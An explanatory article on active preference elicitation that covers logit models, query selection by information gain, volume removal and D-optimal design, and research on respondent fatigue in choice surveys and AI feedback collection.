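# Respondent fatigue and query budgets in active elicitation of human preferences

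## What is a system learning when it asks people to choose?

Preference elicitation means finding out what people value by asking them questions. In its active form, a computer program asks a person to choose between options, revises its estimate of what the person cares about after each answer, and uses that estimate to pick the next question. The aim is to learn a lot from few questions, because people may answer less carefully as they go on, which researchers call respondent fatigue, and because every project has a query budget, a limit on the number of questions set by the available time, money and patience.

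To learn how someone would allocate a kidney, a system can show them short descriptions of two patients who need a transplant and ask which one should get the only available organ. Each such question is a query. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to make these choices as a test case for AI tools meant to reflect the moral views of the people they affect. The table below shows a query from that study, reproduced in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024). The two columns on the right describe an invented respondent.

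| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Weight per unit | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours of work after the transplant | 10 | 30 | 0.04 | −0.8 |
| Years of life gained | 25 | 25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Elderly dependents | 3 | 0 | 0.40 | +1.2 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 1 | 0.15 | +0.6 |

With the values that Boerstler and colleagues allowed for each feature, these four features alone can describe 480 different patients, which make nearly 115,000 pairs of patients. A person might answer a few dozen, so the system has to learn a rule that predicts the person's choices on pairs they never saw.

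### Utility, weights and scale

The usual rule gives each patient a score, called the utility, and predicts that the respondent will tend to choose the patient with the higher score. (Using this word doesn't commit anyone to utilitarianism, since, as Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues point out, the score can rest on a patient's past misbehaviour as easily as on years of life saved.) In the simplest version, the utility is the sum of the patient's features, each multiplied by a weight for how much it counts for this respondent. For the respondent in the table, Patient A scores 4.85 and Patient B 3.85, so A leads by 1.0.

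Both patients would gain 25 years of life, so that feature cancels out, and the answer gives no information about how much weight years gained should have. More generally, comparisons can reveal only differences in utility, not its absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

People don't always choose the option with the higher utility, so the rule needs some room for error. The standard way to add it is the logit model, which machine-learning researchers usually call the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options:

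P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (u(A) − u(B))))

Here u is the utility and s is the scale, which sets how strongly choices follow the weights. If A's utility is 1.0 higher, a person with a scale of 3 picks A about 95% of the time, compared with 73% at a scale of 1 and 57% at 0.3. Bierlaire shows in *Derivation of the logit model* that every option becomes equally likely as the scale approaches zero, and that the probability of choosing the option with the highest utility approaches 100% as the scale grows without limit.

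A low scale can reflect carelessness, but it can also mean that the model omits something the respondent cares about. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) defines differences in scale by the influence of everything the model leaves out, relative to what it includes. If the learner has no data on patients' ages, a respondent who thinks hard about each patient's age will look just as erratic as someone who clicks at random half the time.

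The scale always multiplies the weights in the formula, so choices reveal only their product. A respondent with the weights in the table and a scale of 0.3 would make the same choices as one with a scale of 1 and weights 0.3 times as large. Analysts usually fix the scale at 1 and let the weights absorb it. This doesn't change the ratios between weights, so for this respondent one dependent still counts as much as ten weekly hours of work. If a person answered every query in the same mildly inattentive state, the learned weights would all shrink by the same factor and the trade-offs would still be correct.

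### How answers change beliefs about the weights

The weights are unknown, so the learner keeps a probability distribution over them, which is a list of candidate weights with a probability for each. An answer raises the probability of the candidates that predicted it and lowers the probability of the rest.

Suppose only two candidate sets of weights remain, each with a probability of 50%. One is the set in the table. The other is identical except that an hour of work counts for 0.14 instead of 0.04, which puts Patient B ahead by 1.0. The person picks A. If the learner assumes a scale of 3, that answer had a 95% chance under the table's weights and a 5% chance under the other set, so the probability of the table's weights rises from 50% to 95%. If it assumes a scale of 0.3, the same answer raises the probability only to 57%. Reaching 95% would take ten more answers of A than of B. A person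 who had the table's weights and answered at that scale would need about 67 such queries, on average, to build that lead.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the number of answers needed to tell which of two options a person values more generally grows with the inverse square of the scale, so halving the scale requires roughly four times the query budget. In the example, a learner that assumes a scale of 3 when the person is answering at 0.3 will be 95% sure after a single answer, when it should be only 57% sure.

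Real systems do the same thing with many more candidates. They follow Bayes' rule, under which each candidate's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the answer under that candidate. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) starts with every candidate equally likely, applies the rule with the logit formula after each comparison, and draws random samples from the result because the full distribution is too unwieldy to write down. A learner can instead start from what is already known about other people. Some systems keep only a best estimate and a margin of error, but the logic is similar.

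In random questioning, the learner draws each query without regard to earlier answers, while in adaptive questioning it picks one that should help to separate the candidates that are still plausible. In the example, a pair of patients who differ only in their dependents would not help, since both sets of weights predict the same answer, but a pair that sets dependents against work hours would separate them. Random questioning will sometimes produce the unhelpful pair, which adaptive questioning avoids by scoring possible queries, often by information gain, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the weights.

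Random and adaptive questioning learn from answers in the same way. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), the random baseline also updates its beliefs after each answer and differs only in how it picks questions, which makes the comparison fair. With adaptive questioning, however, each answer also affects which questions come next, so a bad answer can distort both the estimated weights and the choice of later questions.

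### Where the method is in use

The largest application is in training language models. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a program that scores responses, so that its scores predict the annotators' choices. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The features here are a neural network's internal description of the text, which has 4,096 numbers in one of the smaller models that Liu and colleagues list. One person could hardly answer enough queries to estimate that many weights, so developers pool the answers of many annotators. Some researchers give each annotator a separate scale to allow for differences in reliability.

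*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also adaptively selects which pair of responses to send for judgment, and uses randomly drawn pairs as one baseline. The judge is a large language model, so the experiments do not test the effects of human fatigue.

Personalised assistants are closer to the kidney example because they have to learn one person's weights in one sitting. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns a small set of scoring functions from many users, then estimates how much each function counts for a new user by asking that user to compare pairs of responses. Bose and colleagues ask about criteria directly, such as how much detail the user wants. They ask at most five questions for fifteen criteria and infer the remaining answers from patterns among other users.

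In robotics, the options are movements. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) presents a software library for robots that learn from such choices. In its example query, a person chooses between a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down. The paper points out that the answer gives at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, which is why the choice of query matters so much.

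Market and health researchers run surveys on the same model, called choice experiments. Market researchers also call the method conjoint analysis and the weights partworths. *Quantifying patient preferences for inpatient pharmacist consultation*, a survey in Sichuan, China, describes consultations by features such as the type of hospital, the pharmacist's professional title and the cost, and estimates a weight for each. Ethics tools like the kidney example use the format for judgments about other people's welfare. Researchers have also used it to ask people what self-driving cars should choose and what they consider fair in an algorithm's predictions.

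### What can go wrong as the questions add up

Everything so far assumes that the fiftieth answer comes from the same process as the first. Xing's model gives a convenient way to see how that can fail. It adds a term to the logit formula, so that the log-odds of choosing A, the logarithm of P(A)/P(B), become

b + s × (u(A) − u(B))

where b is a pull towards one option that has nothing to do with its value. Xing lets both b and s differ from one query to the next.

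Suppose that the respondent in the table, answering at a scale of 1, would pick Patient A 73% of the time early in a session, but only 57% of the time by the fiftieth query. Three different changes could each explain this drop by lowering the log-odds from 1.0 to 0.3. The person may be tired, so that the scale has dropped to 0.3. The person may be as alert as before, but the previous query has had an order effect, a pull towards Patient B with b at −0.7. Or the person may have thought about it and now believe that work matters more, so that the weight on an hour of work has risen from 0.04 to 0.075.

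Repeating a single query at the same point in the sequence can't separate these explanations, but asking other queries can help. If the cause is an order effect, putting a different query before this one should bring the figure back to 73%. To separate tiredness from a change of mind, the learner could ask about two patients who differ only in that one has three dependents and the other has none. A tired respondent would favour the patient with dependents 59% of the time, while one who has only come to care more about work would still do so 77% of the time. The learner has to design such queries deliberately, because Xing proves that without further assumptions, no method of analysis can separate value, attention and default tendencies in passively collected choices, however large the sample.

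Noise, order effects and real changes in preference need different remedies. Noisier answers are the easiest to handle, because the noise still averages out over enough answers, though more are needed as it grows. The designer can also shorten the session or give late answers less weight. If the order stays the same, collecting more answers doesn't correct an order effect and only makes the learner more confident in a wrong estimate. The designer has to vary the order so that the effects cancel out. If the preference itself has changed, there is no error to remove. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving different weight to answers from different times when a change is legitimate, and reserving noise-robust methods for answers that vary arbitrarily.

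Uneven noise, however, can reverse the ranking a model infers. Say a person's utilities for three patients, D, E and F, are 2, 1 and 0. While fresh, at a scale of 1, the person picks E over F 73% of the time. Later, at a scale of 0.1, the person picks D over E 52% of the time and D over F 55% of the time. The patient with the higher utility is chosen more often in every pairing. Yet a logit model that assumes one scale throughout, fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, will rank E above D, because D appears only in the later, noisier comparisons and so has a smaller overall share of wins. Xing gives an example of the same reversal.

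One response is to let the scale vary in the analysis. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* does this by making the scale depend on a task's place in the sequence. *Guidance or Misdirection?*, another health study, tests separately whether giving respondents feedback changes their consistency or their tastes. These models are sensible, but their results depend on their assumptions. Hess and Train warn that a parameter labelled "scale" will also capture any other pattern that makes all the weights rise and fall together, and they criticise many published papers for claiming to have separated scale from these other patterns.

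Misspecification, a mismatch between how the learner assumes people choose and how they actually choose, also makes answers harder to interpret. Someone who gives dependents extra weight only when the patient is young is following a consistent rule, but a learner that assumes a plain weighted sum will treat some of the answers as noise. The mismatch exists from the first query, so it shouldn't count as fatigue.

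The hardest case to classify is the person who starts out weighing every feature and ends up deciding based on dependents alone. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The person may be mentally fatigued and dropping features to save effort, in which case the early answers are more trustworthy. Or the person may have had no settled view at the start and worked one out by answering, which psychologists call a constructed preference, in which case the late answers are better. A system that discounts late answers to guard against fatigue could therefore discard a considered view, but favouring late answers could build in the effects of fatigue. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues doubt that choices alone can show which explanation applies to a given person, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

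## How does a learner pick its next question, and why are its favourite questions hard to answer?

Suppose a program has to find a whole number between 1 and 100 that someone has in mind, using only yes/no questions. The quickest way is bisection. The program asks whether the number is above 50, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats this with the numbers that remain. Seven questions are enough, because seven yes/no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities.

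Bisection fails if any answer is wrong, because the program then permanently rules out the true number. If each of the seven answers is right 90% of the time, the program finds the true number only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Asking every question three times and using the majority answer raises the success rate to 82%, but that takes 21 questions.

A learner that allows for errors does better if it treats every number as still possible, as the learner in the kidney example did with its candidate weights, so that later answers can make up for a wrong one. Errors still increase the number of answers it needs. A yes/no answer that is always right can carry one bit of information, while one that is right 90% of the time can carry only 0.53 bits. Identifying one of 100 equally likely numbers takes 6.6 bits, so the learner needs more than 12 of these less reliable answers on average to be nearly sure.

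In this example the error rate is the same for every question, but when people compare options it depends heavily on the question. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical household robot that has to learn how fast it should reach for a plate. If the robot starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be right, bisection leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but hardly anyone could give one, because the two movements look the same. The learner therefore needs to score questions partly by how reliably the person can answer them.

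### Scoring a question before asking it

Most adaptive learners choose each query by scoring the possible ones. For each possible query, the learner uses the logit formula to calculate how likely each answer would be under each of its sampled candidates, then combines these probabilities into a score. It asks the query with the highest score, updates its beliefs, and repeats the process. In the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, the computer scored 500,000 possible queries this way.

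The routine is greedy, meaning it looks only one question ahead. Planning the best sequence of questions would be better, but that problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in general. The 2019 paper included a proof that greedy questioning comes close to the best possible sequence. The longer journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), no longer makes that claim. It notes that information gain lacks adaptive submodularity, which roughly requires that earlier answers never make a question more valuable. The evidence for greedy questioning with information gain is therefore mostly experimental.

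Learners differ in the score they use. Volume removal, which was popular in robotics, measures how much of the learner's belief an answer should cut away. When the learner applies Bayes' rule to an answer, the candidates' probabilities add up to less than 100% until it rescales them, and the shortfall is the volume removed. For a query with two options, the expected shortfall is

2 × p × (1 − p)

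where p is the learner's overall prediction, averaged across the candidates, that the person will choose A. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 50%.

Volume removal gives the same score to two kinds of query where p is 50%, though only one is informative. Half the candidates may predict with certainty that the person will pick A while the other half predict B with equal certainty, so the answer will rule out half of them. But if every candidate gives A and B equal odds, the answer won't help to distinguish between them.

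Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query with two identical options always gets the maximum score. Each option has a 50% chance whatever the person's weights, so the expected shortfall is as large as possible. But after either answer, the learner multiplies every candidate's probability by one half, and rescaling the total to 100% restores its original beliefs. The researchers attribute volume removal's success in practice to the difficulty of finding the best query. The search usually stopped at a query that scored higher than its neighbours and never reached the useless one with the maximum score.

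Information gain, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the weights, avoids this problem. The reason is easier to see when the formula is in terms of the answer:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. H(answer) is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The term after the minus sign is the person's own uncertainty when answering, or how unpredictable the choice would be even to someone who knew the person's weights. The learner computes this for each candidate set of weights and takes the average. A good query therefore has an answer that the learner can't predict but the person can give with little trouble.

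The next table applies both scores to the kidney example. The learner has two candidate sets of weights left, each with 50% probability, and assumes a scale of 1.

| Query | Chance of A, first set | Chance of A, second set | Volume removed | Learner's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical patients | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
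| The original pair (A leads by 1, or B does) | 73% | 27% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| A starker pair (A leads by 2, or B does) | 88% | 12% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| A pair where A leads by 2 under both sets | 88% | 88% | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

Volume removal scores the first three queries equally, while information gain scores the starker pair much higher. The last query is as easy for the person as the starker pair, but the learner gains nothing from it because both sets of weights predict the same answer.

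In machine learning, this form of the score is called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) because it favours queries on which the candidates make confident predictions that contradict each other. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trace the idea to work on the design of experiments in the 1950s. They explain that learners use this form because it requires only the uncertainty about an answer with two possible values, which is much easier to compute than the uncertainty about thousands of weights.

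The person's uncertainty in this formula, however, is an estimate from the learner's model, not a measurement. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as that model. If the learner assumes a scale of 3, it expects an answer to the original kidney pair to provide 0.72 bits of information. If the person is answering at a scale of 0.3, the answer provides 0.016 bits. A learner that doesn't lower its assumed scale as a person tires will keep choosing questions suited to someone alert.

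### D-optimal design and the perfect dilemma

Statisticians have an older approach called D-optimal design, which many recent systems for training language models have adopted. It works from a single best estimate of the weights. As Liu and colleagues explain, each comparison adds the following amount to a running total called the information matrix:

p × (1 − p) × d dᵀ

Here p is the predicted chance that the person chooses A, and d is the list of feature-by-feature differences between the two options. The grid d dᵀ shows which weights, and which combinations of weights, the comparison tests. A D-optimal learner picks the queries that maximize the determinant of the total, because a larger determinant means a smaller region of weights that still fit the answers.

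The grid grows with the square of the differences between the options, so it is larger when they are further apart. Identical options add nothing to the total, because all their differences are zero. But the factor p(1 − p) is largest when the learner expects a near-tie. It is 0.25 when the learner gives A a 50% chance, 0.20 at 73%, and only 0.05 at 95%.

If the options differ in only one feature, the learner can't have both a large difference and an unpredictable answer, because a larger difference makes the answer more predictable. The best compromise is a query where the person would choose the better option about 92% of the time, so the query is quite easy. With several features the conflict disappears, because the learner can make large differences that cancel out. For example, it can give one patient many more dependents and the other many more hours of work. The learner can then infer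 a lot from the answer about how the person trades one feature against the other.

People also struggle with this kind of question. The two patients are easy to tell apart, unlike the robot's two speeds, but the person has to weigh strong opposing considerations that almost balance. Market researchers call such queries utility-balanced, and choosing them based on earlier answers can also bias the estimated weights.

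### What people made of the easier questions

Bıyık and colleagues first compared information gain with volume removal on simulated users, 100 for each of four tasks: an abstract control problem, a car driving near another vehicle, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past an obstacle. Each simulated user had random weights and answered according to the logit model. With information gain, the learner learned the weights faster in all four tasks, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers.

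They then tried both methods on people, with 15 participants for the driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a physical robot arm. Participants first ranked the features by importance, which was meant to help them stay consistent. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one.

After each question, participants rated how easy the choice was from 1 to 7. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, a statistically significant difference in each. They also said whether they could tell the two options apart. Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't distinguish, and information gain produced significantly fewer in the driving and tossing tasks. The difference wasn't significant for the robot arm.

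At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants watched two movements, one based on the weights learned by each method. They significantly preferred the one from the information gain method. This matters more than the ratings of ease because it suggests that the easier questions also gave a more accurate estimate of what people wanted.

These results give good reason to prefer information gain to volume removal, even though the groups were small. They are weaker evidence on whether adaptive questions are easy in general, because nobody in the user studies answered randomly chosen questions. The simulations did include random questions, and information gain was only slightly better than those at avoiding wrong answers. Most of its improvement over volume removal came from fixing a problem that volume removal had created.

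Adaptive questioning can also make people impatient simply because they have to wait for each question. In a separate study, Bıyık and colleagues had 15 participants train a robot arm by giving one demonstration and answering 15 volume-removal queries. The computer took about 45 seconds to produce each query, and several participants complained about the wait. One also found it tricky to work out the purpose of the questions.

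### Letting people answer "about equal"

One remedy for near-ties is to stop forcing a choice. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues added a third answer, "about equal", along with a number δ for the smallest difference in utility that a person can perceive. The chance of choosing A becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (u(A) − u(B))))

with the same formula for B the other way round, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". When δ is zero, the third answer never occurs and the formula is the ordinary logit model again. With δ at 1, which is the value they used, someone facing an exact tie says "about equal" 46% of the time. That falls to 38% when one option leads by 1, and to 10% when it leads by 3.

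Letting users answer "about equal" reduced the number of wrong answers in the simulations and made learning faster. Part of the improvement came from the information in those answers, because knowing that two options are close in value narrows down the weights. When the learner ignored "about equal" answers, it did worse in three of the four tasks. Allowing them still helped when δ varied between simulated users and the learner had to estimate it. It also fixed the worst fault of volume removal, which was that two identical options got the maximum score.

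The user studies didn't offer "about equal" as an answer, so they can't show how real people would use it. In simulations, the formula alone determines when a user gives that answer. A tired person might give it to avoid thinking, and the learner would then treat the options as close in value even though the person had hardly looked at them.

### Why the questions get harder

Information gain favours easy questions, while D-optimal design favours near-ties, where the respondent values the options almost equally. Both are sensible measures of how useful an answer is, and they conflict less than they seem to because the questions worth asking change over the course of an interview.

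At the start, the candidates disagree widely. Some predict that the person will clearly prefer A and others that the person will clearly prefer B, so the learner can find a query that is both informative and easy. After enough answers, the surviving candidates resemble one another and agree about every comparison with a clear winner. When their predictions are close together, information gain is approximately proportional to

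p × (1 − p) × V

where V is the variance, across the candidates, of A's lead over B. The factor p(1 − p) is the one from D-optimal design. For a given amount of disagreement about the lead, the best query is now the one closest to a tie.

For example, suppose the person's ideal reaching speed for the robot is 3.2 metres per second, their utility falls by 1 for each metre per second away from it, and they answer at a scale of 1. The learner bisects the range, each time offering the midpoints of the lower and upper halves. The table shows what happens if the person gets every answer right.

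| Question | Range still open (m/s) | Speeds offered (m/s) | Lead of the better speed | Chance that the person picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 10 | 2.5 or 7.5 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 2 | 0 to 5 | 1.25 or 3.75 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 3 | 2.5 to 5 | 3.13 or 4.38 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 4 | 2.5 to 3.75 | 2.81 or 3.44 | 0.15 | 54% |

The chance of getting all four right is only 31%. The better speed's lead can never be larger than the distance between the two speeds, which halves at each step, though the lead itself doesn't have to shrink every time. Offering speeds that are further apart wouldn't make the fourth question easier, because a choice between 0 and 6.25 also has its midpoint at 3.125, and the better speed would still lead by only 0.15.

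When utility is a weighted sum, the learner can make a question slightly easier by scaling up the differences between the options, which leaves the trade-off unchanged. In the kidney example, one extra dependent against eight extra hours of work gives a lead of 0.08. Three dependents against 24 hours tests the same trade-off with a lead of 0.24, which raises the chance of the better answer from 52% to 56%. The learner can scale up the differences only until the features reach the ends of their ranges.

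Bıyık and colleagues ran simulations that fit this account but test it only indirectly. They counted wrong answers at each point in the sequence and found that information gain led to fewer than volume removal, especially in the early queries. This would be expected if questions that are both easy and informative run out. But the advantage could also fade because volume removal improves, rather than because information gain gets worse. The finding supports the idea that the early questions are the easy ones, but it doesn't establish how steeply the difficulty rises after that.

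The simulated users also never got tired. Their scale stayed the same, so any change in their error rate came from the questions. With real people, an adaptive interview gets harder just as they may be starting to tire, and both effects raise the error rate. In the example, a fresh person picks the better speed 75% of the time on the third question, and a tired person with a scale of 0.3 would do so 75% of the time on the first. Someone who looked only at the error rate could mistake the effect of harder questions for fatigue, or the reverse. Randomly chosen questions avoid this confusion because their average difficulty doesn't change during the interview.

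Errors on near-ties also do more damage than their small stakes suggest. Zhou and Biyik's learner updates its estimate after each answer, and the update is largest when it had predicted that both answers were equally likely. All else being equal, the answers that people give least reliably therefore change its estimate the most.

### What adaptive selection saves

The potential savings are large, and some of the best recent results come from seeking out near-ties. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider a learner that has a pool of paired responses from a language model and wants to predict the preferred response in every pair. For each pair, the learner has an estimated lead and a margin of error. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the learner already knows which response wins, and it has no reason to ask again even if the margin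 is wide. Their greedy method asks about the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − size of the estimated lead

which is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero.

They illustrate the saving with a simple case of ten pairs, each of which tests a different weight. Nine have a lead of 1 and the tenth has a lead of only 0.1. A method that looks only at the margins spreads its queries almost evenly, so it keeps asking about all ten pairs until it has settled the hardest one. The number of queries it needs grows as the number of pairs divided by the square of the smallest lead, which is 1,000 here, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The greedy method drops each pair once it has settled it, and needs on the order of 110 queries.

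Zhao and Jun also prove an instance-dependent guarantee for a second, more elaborate method. Unlike earlier worst-case guarantees, this one depends on the actual leads in the pool, so its bound on the number of queries is lower when most pairs are easy. They show that the bound's main term is within a constant factor of the best any reliable method could achieve, provided no lead is too large.

The proof assumes that every answer is an independent draw from the logit model. That is reasonable when different annotators answer, but one person can't give hundreds of independent answers to the same near-tie. Near-ties need many answers because each one is barely better than a coin flip. When the better response leads by 0.1, a person with a logit scale of 1 picks it only 52.5% of the time.

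In an experiment with human preference labels from the AI company Anthropic, the greedy method predicted preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well at first and then stalled, while a simpler rule, always choosing the pair closest to a tie, started slowly and caught up. This fits the idea that a learner should first estimate all the weights roughly and turn to near-ties later. In a further test, each trained model chose the best of eight responses, and two other AI models judged the choices. The greedy method did better in every comparison, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

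In the main experiment, people had given their labels before the algorithm chose anything, and the algorithm only decided which stored answers to reveal. Nobody answered the sequence of questions it selected, so the experiment couldn't detect any harm from asking one hard question after another.

Swiss tournaments, which are common in chess, offer another way to find near-ties, because each round pairs players with similar scores. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) applies this to rating 100 items, choosing pairs with the score p(1 − p). The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, about 86% fewer than the more than 17,500 that random pairs analysed with the Bradley–Terry model needed to overtake it. Above about 15,000 comparisons, comparing every item with every other and counting the wins worked better.

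The paper calls its score an approximation to information gain, but the score leaves out the person's uncertainty and includes only the learner's. Like volume removal, it gives the highest possible score to a pair of equally good items. It probably works here because each item has its own unknown value, so two items with the same rating after a few rounds may actually have very different values. All the answers came from simulated judges, who were as reliable on the last comparison as on the first. The method also needs each round's results before it can choose new pairs, whereas a researcher can prepare random pairs in advance.

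### When random questions do as well

Adaptive selection doesn't always beat random selection. Zhou and Biyik tested information gain on neural networks that learned from 60 comparisons of robot movements, after a warm-up of eight. The labels were simulated, and roughly 5% to 15% were wrong. They tried five ways of representing the network's uncertainty, each with both adaptive and random queries. Adaptive queries clearly improved results with three of the five. They gave no improvement with dropout, a common technique that estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network. With the researchers' own method, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

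That last result is encouraging. Even with random queries, their method did as well as or better than the other four. Making better use of each answer can apparently save as many questions as choosing them cleverly, without making them harder to answer.

The choice of score also mattered. Zhou and Biyik tried picking the query whose answer the learner was most uncertain about, and picking the query on which the sampled networks' predicted choices varied most. Neither rule beat random questions for the two methods that learned best overall. Information gain was the only score that did at least about as well as random selection for all five methods. This supports the argument for subtracting the person's uncertainty, at least with simulated answers. With labels from a crowd of human annotators, none of the five methods predicted the answers well. The researchers attributed this to differences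 in the annotators' preferences, which a model of a single person can't represent.

Some of the strongest evidence against asking about near-ties comes from training language models. Melikidze and colleagues used a large language model to label pairs of responses, and found that three established adaptive methods for choosing the pairs did worse than random selection. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen pairs raised the average score on four tests by 0.046, compared with 0.016 to 0.023 for the adaptive methods. The researchers treated differences below 0.008 as noise. Two of the three methods are designed to find the best responses, so they often compared two strong answers, and the model being trained could learn little from the difference.

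Melikidze and colleagues got much better results by doing the reverse. They picked pairs in which one response was likely to be far better than the other, while still allowing for uncertainty about which responses were good. This raised the average score by 0.120 to 0.127. The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 randomly chosen ones. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full original dataset.

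Part of the disagreement with Zhao and Jun comes from what each system has to learn. A learner that must predict the winner of every pair eventually has to learn the close ones too, but clear contrasts may be enough to teach a language model what a good response looks like. When one response is obviously better, the label is less likely to be wrong and the pair should be easier to judge, which could make such pairs useful when annotators are tired.

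## How soon do people tire of answering?

Unlike the simulated users in these experiments, real people tire, and researchers have argued since the 1990s about how soon. Much of the argument goes back to a single dataset, from a choice experiment of up to 16 two-option queries. Bradley and Daly (1994) reported that scale fell significantly over the experiment, meaning that answers became noisier, and they attributed this to fatigue. Other researchers took this as a reason to keep surveys short. In a review of ridership forecasts for California's high-speed rail line, Brownstone and colleagues (2010) even suggested that results are unreliable unless the model allows for answers getting noisier.

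### Estimating a scale for every query

*Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) returned to the question with five travel surveys from the United States, the UK, Denmark and Australia. People chose between journeys that differed in features such as travel time and cost, and most answered between 8 and 16 queries, in random order. Randomizing the order keeps the effect of harder queries late in a survey from being mistaken for fatigue, and it isn't clear that most earlier studies took this precaution.

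The first part of their test gives each place in the sequence its own scale but keeps one set of weights for the whole survey. In query number t, the log-odds of choosing A over B become

αₜ × (u(A) − u(B))

with α fixed at 1 for the first query. A value of 0.5 at the tenth query would mean that the scale had halved since the start. Fatigue should push the values down as the survey goes on, and learning how the task works should push them up. The table shows estimates from the ordinary logit model for eight groups of respondents.

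| Respondents | 2nd query | 4th query | 8th query | Last query (15th or 16th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, sample 1 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 2 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.17 | – |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 3 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.23 | – |
| UK rail | 1.19 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| Danish commuters | 0.94 | 2.06 | 1.21 | – |
| Danish non-commuters | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 | – |
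| Sydney commuters | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| Sydney non-commuters | 1.27 | 0.81 | 1.33 | 1.09 |

Most of these differences from the first query are within the margin of error, and seven of the eight groups finished at or above their starting level. A ninth group, commuters in another Australian city, showed no sign of fatigue either.

Judged by scale alone, the Danish non-commuters seem to tire sharply after one question. Hess and colleagues traced this to people reading from left to right. In the first question, so many people picked the option on the left that travel time had no significant effect on their choices. Those choices were easy to predict, so the estimated scale was high. Once people started comparing the journeys, the bias toward the left-hand option weakened and the scale appeared to drop.

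Letting the scale vary also made almost no difference to the estimated trade-offs, which are what planners want from these surveys. In the third Atlanta sample, people would pay an estimated $8.12 to save an hour of travel with a single scale, and $8.09 with a separate scale for each query. For the Danish non-commuters, the estimate went from 33.6 to 32.7 kroner. This is reassuring for surveys that ask queries in random order, because any extra noise affects all the trade-offs alike. In an adaptive interview, late queries test different trade-offs from early ones, so extra noise could affect some trade-offs more than others.

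The second part of the test drops the assumption that all the weights rise and fall together, and estimates a separate set of weights for each place in the sequence. This can detect people starting to care more about cost and less about time, which the first part can't. But the estimates are less precise, because each draws on fewer answers. For the Sydney non-commuters, each of the 16 models had to estimate seven numbers from 205 answers.

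Separate weights fitted significantly better in every group except the first Atlanta sample. Most of the variation had no clear direction, but people in the third Atlanta sample, for example, became more sensitive to both tolls and travel time. Across the surveys, the amounts people would pay rose more often than they fell. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may dislike any cost at first and then learn what they would get for it. They also acknowledge that a growing focus on a few features could reflect either learning or fatigue, the same ambiguity that Keswani and colleagues described.

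The design of Bradley and Daly's survey may explain why their result was so different. The survey gave each person nine options and drew random pairs from them until the answers implied a complete ranking. Hess and colleagues think people may have got bored of seeing the same options again. The stopping rule may also have made the late queries harder. Nine options make 36 pairs, but people answered only 13 on average, so the survey must have skipped pairs whose order followed from earlier answers. The order of two options next to each other in a person's ranking is the hardest to infer, so those pairs would tend to remain until late. A model with one set of average weights doesn't capture how close a pair is for a particular person, so the less predictable answers would lower its estimate of scale.

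### Learning first, fatigue later

The other studies that Hess and colleagues review have mixed results. Adamowicz and colleagues found neither learning nor fatigue over eight queries, and Hole found no change over nine simple queries whose options differed only in time and cost. Phillips and colleagues found noisier answers in the second half of a 12-query survey. Savage and Waldman found that quality declined among people who answered online but not by post. Bech and colleagues gave different people 5, 9, 13 or 17 queries. Those with 17 were slightly less consistent than those with 5, but those with 9 were more consistent.

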